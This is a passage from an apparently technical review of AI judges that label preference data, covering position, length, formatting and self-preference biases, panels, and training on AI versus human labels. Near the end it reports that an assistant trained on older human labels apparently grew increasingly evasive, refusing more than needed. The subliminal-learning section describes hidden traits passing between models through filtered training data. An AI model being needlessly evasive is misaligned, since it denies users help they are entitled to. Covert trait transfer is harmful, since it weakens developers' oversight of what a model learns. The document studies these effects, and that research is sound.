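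If the judge names only a winner, its verdicts on this pair are A and then B, and the developer has no probabilities to average. The developer can discard the pair, but the dataset then has too few close calls. The developer can instead record a tie, which trains the reward model to give both responses the same score. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested the tie rule on five judges from 2024 and 2025. On MT-Bench, where human raters could also call a tie, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with them by 4.7 points. On LLMBar, where every pair has a better response, it lowered all five judges' agreement by between 1.5 and 11 points, because many of the verdicts it replaced with ties had been correct.

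Discarding contradictory verdicts or counting them as ties also makes the remaining labels look perfectly consistent, though the judge is still as sensitive to order as before. It is better to get the judge to contradict itself less often. With a plain prompt, the tie rule produced ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench pairs judged by Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 12.5% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores. Averaging has a similar limit when judges are very confident, because scores of 0.99 in one order and 0.01 in the other average to 0.50, which is effectively a tie.

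Another option, which takes less compute, is to show each pair once, in random order. Position will still make some individual labels wrong, but the errors no longer favour any kind of response, so the bias becomes noise. This works because position is part of the prompt, and a reward model scores each response separately, without information about which slot it was in. Swapping the order doesn't correct for length or formatting, which are properties of the response itself. When Xu and colleagues applied order swapping with a majority vote to judges that favoured elaborate answers, the judges did not get better at picking out the best answers.

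### Length

A judge has a length bias if it prefers a longer response when the extra words add nothing, so a test needs pairs with the same content at different lengths. Soumik had a model expand 50 responses to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, and let the judge call a tie. The score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer version minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. Soumik used a second set of pairs to compare markdown formatting with plain prose in the same way.

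| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik also cut 25 complete answers down to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs. So even the judges with a length bias can detect missing content, and so can Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favoured answers without padding.

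Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 of their judges, and they advise against treating length as a leading concern under standard prompts. Their judges included all five in the table, and the correlation for Llama 3.3 70B was just 0.0011. But their test used ordinary response pairs, in which length varies with quality, so averaging could easily hide a preference for padding. Soumik's sample is small, but its design is better for detecting this bias.

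The kind of extra text also matters. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements, then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some of them. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated version in every pair of equal quality, but it penalised obvious filler. The preference was strong in Llama 3.1 8B and close to zero in GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, though the researchers had only one to three sets of answers for each of the strongest models. In Yin and colleagues' length test on maths answers, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 94% of the time and the smaller Gemma 4 76% of the time. Developers who use a cheap judge for a large labelling job are therefore the most exposed to these biases.

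### Correcting for length by regression

Lee and colleagues corrected human ratings for length with a logistic regression, and the same method works for a judge. The regression predicts whether A wins from the ratio of A's length to B's. Suppose the fitted log-odds are 0.2 + 1.6 × (ratio − 1). If A's responses are typically 1.25 times as long, the log-odds are 0.6 and A wins about 65% of the time. Setting the ratio to 1 leaves log-odds of 0.2, so A's estimated win rate at equal length is 55%. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a version widely used for chatbot rankings. It removes the length term from the regression, which brings the rankings closer to those based on human votes.

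This correction changes the reported win rate but not the individual labels, so a developer who wants unbiased training data has to adjust each label. If the judge gives the longer response a probability of 0.65 and the regression estimates that length added 0.5 to the log-odds, subtracting that amount lowers the log-odds from 0.62 to 0.12 and the label becomes 0.53.

The difficulty is knowing how much to attribute to length. Longer responses often contain something useful, such as a missing step or a warning, and the regression may treat that as bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also describes work arguing that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. Xu and colleagues show that comparisons alone can never settle the matter. In their model, the probability that the judge chooses the first response is

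$$\sigma\big(\theta_1 - \theta_2 + c\,(x_1 - x_2) + \kappa\big)$$

where θ is a response's quality, *x* is 1 for an elaborate response and 0 for a terse one, *c* is the length bias and κ is the position term. Suppose the judge behaves as though an elaborate response is 1 point better than a terse one. Perhaps it really is 1 point better and *c* is 0, or perhaps the two are equally good and *c* is 1. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts, in this comparison and in every other. Adding some amount to the quality of every elaborate response and subtracting it from *c* never changes a prediction. The researchers multiplied the number of comparisons by 26 and gained no information about *c*. The position term doesn't have this problem, because the same response can appear in either slot.

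Any correction that uses only the comparisons therefore depends on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. Correction helped a lot where this was roughly true. On one part of LLMBar designed to mislead judges, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer response in 40% of pairs, although the longer response was better in only 13%. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the right answers from 58% to 86%, though fitting the correction required some of those answers. Among summaries that people had rated, longer ones tended to be better, and the judge's ranking recovered a smaller share of the best summaries after correction (0.43, down from 0.52). In simulations, correction began to do harm once the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

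One solution is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare them. The quality terms cancel, so the verdict measures the length bias *c* directly. Using 40 such pairs, Xu and colleagues could estimate the bias without assuming anything about how length relates to quality, though their estimate applies only to the kind of padding they added. Another solution is to choose pairs of similar length, so that a length bias has little effect.

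### Formatting and tone

Formatting bias is separate from length bias. In the table above, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers but strongly preferred markdown. Soumik also had two people compare 30 of the formatting pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what readers want, but the gap between them and those four models is large.

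In a harder test, Yin and colleagues gave wrong maths answers professional formatting, with headers and typeset equations, and left the correct answers in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 97.6% of the time, and the weakest of the three judges did so 91.2% of the time. The two results are compatible because formatting decides many comparisons between equally good responses but rarely outweighs an error that the judge can find. This offers limited reassurance for preference labelling, where many pairs contain no such error.

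Developers can remove the formatting from both responses before judging, as Soumik recommends. This stops the judge from rewarding formatting for its own sake, but also from rewarding a table that makes a comparison easier to read. Asking the judge for its reasoning first is less drastic but also less effective, reducing the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

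Reasoning can worsen a judge's bias toward a confident tone. When *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two responses more assertive, the probability that it was preferred rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with a basic prompt, and by 8 to 14 points with a step-by-step prompt that included qualities such as fluency and authority. The larger shift was apparently because an assertive response scored well on those qualities. Tests of tone also have to keep length constant, since confident or hedged wording can change the word count. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this when it selects pairs for its assertiveness test.

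Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. These models are attractive for labelling because they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models and supply soft labels directly. To separate bias from noise, the researchers sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when they altered one feature. All eight typed decision models were biased in at least three of twelve tests, and good calibration did not prevent this. Emotional tone had the most dramatic effect, reducing a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42% when the better answer had that tone. The 2026 language models were less biased.

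Part of that fall may be justified, however. Both answers in each of these pairs were correct, and the better one was better only in being clearer and more coherent. An angry or fearful rewrite can easily make an answer less clear. To check whether the editing itself had lowered the quality, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had people compare 500 responses with their longer or more emotional rewrites.

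### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic judge prefers a response because it agrees with the user. A clean test would keep both responses fixed and change only the opinion the user expresses in the prompt. The closest controlled tests instead give the judge a supposed majority opinion, such as that 90% of people believe response B is better. When Yin and colleagues did this, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the better response 95.4% of the time, Gemma 4 90.2% and gpt-oss-120b 88.4%. Lukassen and colleagues found that several typed decision models sided with the supposed majority.

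These results are probably weak evidence about sycophancy. A claim about what most people think is clearly irrelevant to which response is better, but the user's opinion is part of the conversation, and a judge applying a principle of choosing the more helpful response has some reason to consider it. Something like order swapping could help with factual questions. A developer could present the same pair twice, with the user leaning toward a different answer each time, and average the two labels.

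### Warning the judge

Yin and colleagues tried two corrections that need no training or statistics. They either added a warning describing the bias to the prompt, or had the judge criticise its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again. They tested each bias on 500 pairs of responses. The table shows the share of pairs on which the judge chose the better response, first with the plain prompt and then with the warning.

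| Misleading feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |
| Assertive wording | 99.0% → 99.0% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Formatting | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |
| Claimed majority | 95.4% → 96.8% | 88.4% → 89.0% | 90.2% → 95.8% |

The warning worked best against invented citations, which were by far the most misleading feature. Self-critique helped more with length, raising Gemma 4's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6%, but less with citations. Claude Opus 4.6 often identified a citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged its original verdict unbiased.

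These tests can't show that the bias has gone. In the citation, wording and formatting tests, the misleading feature was always on the wrong answer. A judge that marked down every response with a citation would get a perfect score on the citation test, but it would also mark down good responses that cite real sources. Yin and colleagues report that self-critique didn't turn correct verdicts on the citation pairs into wrong ones, but overcorrection could only help on these pairs. Lukassen and colleagues avoid the problem by adding citations and padding to the better response in some pairs and to the worse one in others. Any developer who adds a warning to a labelling prompt should test it the same way.

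### Biases that people share

Human labels need several of the same corrections. Human raters also favour length and flattery, so checking a model judge against their labels is a poor way to detect either bias. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and models.

Removing position bias doesn't make a judge's preferences match people's. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the effect of order separately and uses a limited set of human comparisons to estimate what people prefer. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that simply mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels does not generally remove the bias.

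Whether to correct a model judge for a preference it shares with people depends on what the labels are for. Labels meant to predict users' choices should reflect users' preference for longer answers. If the labels are meant to record accuracy, that preference is an error, and correcting it will lower the judge's agreement with uncorrected human labels even as its labels become more accurate.

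## Choosing the model that judges

Position, length and style biases differ a great deal between judges, so a developer can avoid some of them by picking the right model. The judge can be a model stronger than the policy, a model of about the same size, the policy itself, a model from another company, or a panel of several models whose verdicts the developer combines.

A stronger judge tends to make fewer mistakes, but a company training its best model has nothing stronger of its own to use. A judge closely related to the policy may favour text that resembles its own, and it may pass on traits that nobody meant to teach.

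### Size and ability

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of model size by having three versions of PaLM 2 label summary pairs. The largest agreed with the human label on 78.0% of pairs, the middle one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%. Human raters agree with one another on an estimated 73% to 77% of pairs in this dataset. The largest model therefore appears to match a person, though this comparison probably overstates its ability, because the researchers tested the models only on pairs where the human rater had been very sure of the choice. They suggest that position bias partly explains why the smaller models agreed less often. They also point out that the judge labels each pair once and is not used during reinforcement learning, so even a very large one may be affordable.

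Those models date from 2023. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent figures in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They gave each of 20 models 100 pairs of responses in which one was clearly better, leading by at least 2.5 points out of 10 in scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among Meta's Llama models, the 3-billion-parameter version picked the better response 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The 8-billion version picked it 77% of the time and the 70-billion version 84%.

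Very small judges therefore still fail, but beyond a certain size, larger models scored little better on this test. Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 81%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 671 billion scored 82%. With only 100 pairs per model, gaps of a few points could be due to chance, and pairs this easy can't show how judges differ on close calls. The scores also measure agreement with two other models, whereas Lee and colleagues measured agreement with people.

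Three large models (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.5-Air) scored between 51% and 55%, though they can probably detect such obvious differences. The comparison prompt asked for a single letter, which may not suit models that normally reason at length first. Whatever the cause, a developer should test a candidate judge with the exact prompt that will produce the labels.

### Telling self-preference from good judgement

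A judge has a self-preference if it rates its own outputs above equally good outputs by other models. This bias is hard to measure because we first have to know whether the outputs are equally good. When GPT-4 prefers its own summary to a weaker model's, its summary may actually be better.

The best-known early evidence that models favour their own text comes from a 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, who tested models on news summaries. They reported that models recognise their own text, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured that text. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that early tests of this kind did not compare the judge's votes with the actual quality of the texts.

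Later researchers looked at cases where independent evidence showed that the judge's own response was worse. Even these cases can mislead. Suppose a model gets a maths problem wrong and then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one. If the problem is too hard for it, it may guess, and choose its own wrong answer about half the time. It might choose another model's wrong answer just as often, in which case choosing its own isn't evidence of self-preference.

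Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. For each question on which the judge's response had lost to a reference response, they found other models' responses that had also lost to it. They asked the judge to compare those with the same reference, and counted as self-preference only the extra probability that the judge gave its own response. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers about 43%, a self-preference of 19.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.5%, but its self-preference was 0.3 points.

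The researchers reran four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In half of the experiments, the result was no longer statistically significant.

The result reversed on the news summaries from the 2024 study, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' losing summaries. This reversal is less certain than the other results because GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost. Two losing responses can also differ in quality, since one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. But across all the experiments, the judges' win rates correlated strongly (0.85) with those of their matched models, so the matching seems fair on average.

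The remaining tenth averages very different cases. Self-preference almost disappeared on one set of maths problems, but about a fifth of it remained for following instructions and about a third for questions that test truthfulness. Those open-ended tasks are closer to ordinary preference labelling than maths is. The remaining bias also varied widely between models. On MMLU, it rose with every step in size among the Qwen 2.5 models, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. A larger judge can therefore make fewer mistakes overall and still favour itself more. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce self-preference, and seemed to increase it in the Qwen models.

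### Comparing responses of equal quality

Yang and colleagues instead looked for pairs in which neither response was better. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, and treated two responses as equal if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than a quarter of a point. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the responses by quality and agreed with this sorting on 79.8% of pairs, even though the researchers had chosen hard cases.

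Each model then judged pairs that included its own response, in both orders. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response both times in 74.1% of pairs. For a baseline, the researchers designated one response in advance in pairs written by other models, and LongCat chose that response both times in 43.4% of cases. The difference of 30.7 percentage points was the largest of any model. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own response in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three showed no clear bias, and the better judges were not consistently fairer.

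The baseline can't remove the judge's general tastes in style, although the researchers intended it to. It counts each pair of responses by other models twice, with a different response designated each time. If the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, it chooses the designated response in exactly one of the two cases, so the baseline is always half the share of pairs with consistent verdicts. It therefore corrects only for inconsistency. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes in them would appear to favour itself, even if it could not recognise its own text.

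A judge's preference for its own style can be as harmful to a developer as favouritism, since it biases the labels in the same direction. The remedy may differ, because hiding the author's name would not remove a preference for style. Yang and colleagues tried asking the judge to pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% for four of the models with the most self-preference. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat and much smaller, on average, for the other three.

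### Judges that know who wrote the text

To rule out any effect of writing style, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had the judges evaluate choices that involved no writing. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The selections still differed enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

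All ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven rated their own selections higher on average, Kimi K2.6 by more than a full point, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers removed two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, then fitted a statistical model that accounted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge. This reduced the average self-preference to 0.003 points. They also found no significant average self-preference when they included all ten judges and let the effect vary by judge, though individual judges differed considerably.

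In a second experiment, the researchers added a line to the prompt that attributed the selection either to the judge itself or to another language model. The attribution was true half the time. Selections attributed to the judge scored 0.43 points higher than those attributed to another model, and the true author made no measurable difference. All ten judges showed this effect. Compared with their earlier blind ratings, most judges raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as another model's.

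The effect was smaller in the same experiment with 90 research proposals, at 0.196 points on a 10-point scale for overall quality. Judges gave proposals labeled as their own higher marks for novelty but slightly lower marks for feasibility. Chae and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of three commercial judges in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them.

Two effects remain after these controls. First, some models favour their own text, or text in their own style, on open-ended tasks. This bias varies widely between models, and several are biased against their own text. Chae and colleagues' blind test doesn't contradict this, since it removed the style that such a judge might respond to. Second, judges react to being told who wrote a text. A developer can prevent this by leaving all information about authorship out of the labelling prompt, including phrases such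 as "your previous answer".

Self-preference matters less in labelling when the policy writes both responses in a pair, as it usually does. If the policy is also the judge, it can't favour its own response over another model's, but it can still favour a certain style, and that bias may build up if the process repeats. Self-preference matters more when a dataset mixes responses from several models, or when a judge compares a finished policy with its competitors.

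### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often fine-tune a new model, the student, on responses from another model, the generator. If the generator later judges the student, it may reward habits that the student copied from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and distinguishes three ways a generator and a judge can be related: they are the same model, one descends from the other (through fine-tuning or training on its output), or both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

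In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions of Mistral and Qwen that had only been pretrained, to avoid habits learned earlier from other chat models. The three models that had written the training answers then judged the fine-tuned models against each other in pairs on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

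On AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4o as judge gave the Mistral student trained on its own answers 55.1% of wins against Gemini's student. With Gemini as judge, the same GPT-4o student won only 36.8%. The preference leakage score measures how far each student's win rate under its related judge lies above its average under both judges:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA}-\bar{W}_A}{\bar{W}_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-\bar{W}_B}{\bar{W}_B}\right)$$

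Here *W*<sub>AA</sub> is student A's win rate under the judge that generated its data, and *W̄*<sub>A</sub> is its average win rate under judges A and B. GPT-4o's student won 55.1% under GPT-4o and averaged 45.95% across the two judges, so its win rate under GPT-4o was 9.15 points, or 19.9%, above its average. Gemini's student won 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, an average of 54.05%, so its win rate under Gemini was 16.9% above its average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

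The table gives the scores averaged over the two sets of questions.

| Generators that also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. A large score doesn't show which of the two judges is biased, because a strong bias in either one is enough to produce it. When three people compared the students' responses to 100 questions, their verdicts suggested that Gemini favoured its students most, GPT-4o less and Llama least. A score near zero doesn't prove that both judges are fair, either. GPT-4o and Llama may prefer the same kind of answer, and would then give similar verdicts whichever student they were related to.

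Leakage weakened as the judge became less closely related to the generator. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as generators, the Mistral score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were replaced with close relatives from the same series, and to 2.8% with older relatives. Most of the leakage persisted when a Mistral student generated the answers used to train a fresh Mistral model. The original judges still favoured the new model, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the test. Leakage also grew with the share of generated text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

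The bias seems to depend more on style than on recognition. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' responses, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. In a follow-up test with a newer Gemini model, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, and to 9.8% when their formatting was removed.

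Li and colleagues tested both fine-tuning on a model's text and training on its preference labels. For the preference experiment, they first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written text. Mistral then wrote two responses to each prompt, GPT-4o or Gemini chose between them, and the researchers trained Mistral on the choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for fine-tuning on generated text. A lower score makes sense because Mistral never sees text the judge wrote and can learn only which of its own responses the judge prefers.

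That result covers one student model and one pair of judges from 2024, so it doesn't show that leakage through labels is always small. Even if it is small, a policy trained to match one judge's preferences should score well when the same judge evaluates it. Developers therefore need a different judge to evaluate the policy, preferably from another model family. Warning the judge about favouritism didn't reduce the bias in Li and colleagues' tests. A correction fitted to separate examples worked best, reducing their measure of one-sided errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

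### Traits that pass through labels

A model can pick up traits by training on another model's output, even when nothing in the text refers to them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a model an instruction such as "You love cats" and have it write number sequences. They filter out any visible reference to cats and fine-tune a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They ask this copy questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" and count how often it names cats. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits transferred more strongly when both models had the same architecture.

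Preference labels carry much less information from the judge to the policy, because the policy trains on its own responses and the judge only chooses between them. A trait of the judge could still pass to the policy if it slightly shifted the judge's preferences. One label would have almost no effect, but the effect could add up over thousands of labels biased in the same direction.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tested this channel with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as judge and one as student. The judge evaluated number sequences written by the student, and the hidden trait was a preference for cats, lions or pandas. To test for transfer, the researchers had the student choose among these three animals and two others. In one variant, they replaced the original prompt with a bare instruction to produce numbers, so that the judge's evaluations would depend more on the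 numbers.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined scores instead of pairwise labels, and reports that they do pass traits from the judge to the student. The judge was the student's own base model with an added instruction to love an animal. Reinforcement learning also causes many changes unrelated to that animal, so the researchers trained two students from the same starting point, each with a judge told to love a different animal. After 80 updates, they measured how much the two students had diverged in the probability they gave each animal's name, which cancelled out changes common to both. A shift in these probabilities doesn't necessarily change a model's answers, so the paper reports the two separately.

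A fondness for an animal is very different from a trait that would worry a developer, and a judge comparing number sequences has little besides its own traits to base a choice on. When two responses differ in accuracy or usefulness, those differences probably decide most labels. Still, a developer can't filter such a trait out of the labels, because they contain no text. Using a judge from another developer should reduce the risk if a shared base model makes transfer easier. A judge that is an exact copy of the policy, with no added instructions, has no trait to pass on that the policy lacks, but a judge usually works from a principle or a prompt that the policy never sees.

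### Panels

A panel of judges from different developers should dilute the peculiarities of each one, but how much it helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 89.6%. If all three are wrong on the same pairs, the majority is still right on only 80%, and the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to safety measures in general. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated.

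Researchers express the value of a panel as the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The mistakes also went in the same direction. Wrongly answering "contradiction" made up 51% of the errors on those items, although it was the right answer for only 16.5% of the whole set.

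*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, had a similar result. It combined 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt, and together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt for the same model did.

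*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is closer to preference labelling because it used pairs of responses from RewardBench. Ten open models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges on those pairs and 3.36 on another preference dataset. Changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not remove the errors the models shared.

The formula also implies that a panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent judges. With the between-family correlation of 0.34 from *SynthAVE*, three judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, ten are worth 2.5, and no number of judges could be worth 3. Two or three judges from different developers therefore provide much of the benefit, and each further judge adds less but costs as much to run.

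Even so, a panel can be the best judge available. *SynthAVE* found that its panel did better than every member alone. A panel also reduces the influence of any one member's bias towards its own responses or those of its student models. The risk is treating a unanimous vote as near certainty. If a developer converts votes directly into soft labels, ten votes to none becomes a label of 1.00, even though the ten judges provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones. Such labels should be closer to 0.5, for the same reason that Bai and colleagues clamped theirs.

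If all the judges make the same mistake, no method of counting their votes will reveal it. The panel that nearly always preferred a reasoning model's stories, when human readers were much more divided, would have looked extremely reliable to anyone who checked only whether its members agreed. Choosing models from different companies helps less if those models learned from the same generated text, and Li and colleagues' second-generation students show that a judge's preferences can persist when passed on through such text. Since most developers don't disclose their training data, outsiders often can't tell how closely two judges are related.

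## Training on AI labels compared with training on human labels

Developers care about the trained policy, but agreement rates only describe the labels. The most direct test is to train one policy on human labels and another on AI labels, then have people compare the policies' responses. Few researchers have done this, and the result depends partly on how the labels are used in training.

### From labels to a policy

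In the original method, researchers train a reward model on the judge's labels and then use it for reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues describe this as a form of distillation, because one model learns to reproduce another's judgements. Their judge was the large version of PaLM 2, while their reward models and policy were the extra-small version.

A small reward model can agree with human choices almost as often as a much larger judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), GPT-4o matched human choices on 74.3% of a private set of pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 72.1%, and a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters on 71.0%. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studied people's choices between generated websites, found that a reward model with enough training data from the same domain can be more accurate than an off-the-shelf judge and cheaper to run.

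A developer can also skip training a reward model and have the judge score every response during reinforcement learning, which Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF. They took the judge's average score on a scale from 1 to 10, rescaled it to lie between −1 and 1, and used it as the reward. This requires far more judging than labelling pairs does. Their summary task had about 117,000 training posts, and reinforcement learning normally went through them eight times. With one response per post each time, the judge would have to give more than 900,000 scores, compared with 184,000 judgements to label the task's 92,000 pairs in both orders. To limit the computation, they used the extra-small PaLM 2 as the direct judge.

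The remaining route is DPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says DPO often performs well, but that carefully tuned PPO can do better on harder preference data, especially when the policy benefits from trying new responses as it learns.

### How a reward model goes stale

A reward model learns from one set of responses, but training the policy changes the responses it has to score. Suppose the starting policy writes summaries of 100 to 150 characters, and within that range the longer ones are usually better because they leave out less. A reward model can fit these labels by adding a little to the score for every extra character. If the policy then starts writing 300-character summaries, the unchanged reward model will give them even higher scores, although nobody has compared summaries of that length and there is no evidence that the scores are right.

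One remedy is to periodically collect new pairs from the current policy and train a new reward model on them. Meta did this with human labels for Llama 2. An AI judge can label a new batch without the weeks of waiting that a human contract involves, which may matter as much as the lower price. Direct scoring also avoids the problem, because the judge never learned from a narrow sample of the policy's early responses, though it can still misjudge unusual text.

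The reward models in Lee and colleagues' experiment had a version of this problem from the start, because the researchers trained them on public pairs instead of pairs written by their own policy. OpenAI's models had written the summaries, and Anthropic's had written the dialogue. The problem affected both the human-label and AI-label reward models, so the comparison between them is fair. It didn't affect direct scoring, which may look better as a result.

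DPO also learns from fixed pairs, but an experiment in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the mismatch can be harmless over a single round. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 7B on preference data that included each model's own responses, then repeated the training with the datasets swapped. A model judge compared the trained models' responses with those of an older GPT-3 model. Mistral won 71.1% of the time after training on its own data and 68.5% after training on Llama's. Llama won 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither gap is distinguishable from chance. However, half the responses in both datasets came from a stronger model, so the swap changed only the other half.

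### What Constitutional AI's result can show

Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels for harmlessness with AI labels but kept the human labels for helpfulness. To test the trained assistants, crowdworkers conversed with two models at a time and chose the better answer to each message. The researchers converted 8,135 choices about harmlessness and 10,274 about helpfulness into Elo scores, in which only the difference between two scores is meaningful. At a given level of helpfulness, assistants trained with AI harmlessness labels were less harmful than those trained with human ones. Having the AI judge reason before labeling made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

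The testers had instructions to mark down evasive answers. This put the assistant trained on the older human labels at a disadvantage, because those labels had rewarded evasion. Its harmlessness score declined late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it had become increasingly evasive.

A second measurement supports that explanation. The researchers trained a model to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how far a person had succeeded in provoking a harmful answer. Evasive answers do well on this scale, because a person who gets only "I can't answer that" hasn't provoked anything harmful. By this measure, the assistant trained on human labels kept becoming less harmful, as did the assistants trained on AI labels. The human labels had evidently served the researchers' original aim, but that aim had since changed.

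Other differences also make the comparison harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning with AI labels started from a model already fine-tuned on the rewritten, less harmful answers, while the runs with human labels started from a plain pretrained model. Workers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk supplied most of the human labels, while the testers came from another company, Surge AI. More accurate labels probably don't explain the gain, because the AI judges were slightly less accurate than a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels when both were tested on 438 pairs written by the researchers.

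Bai and colleagues didn't have people relabel the harmful prompts under the new instructions, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the labels' source from the effect of the criterion. The result is still useful in practice, because a developer that has changed its criterion can do better with new AI labels than with old human ones.

### The direct comparison

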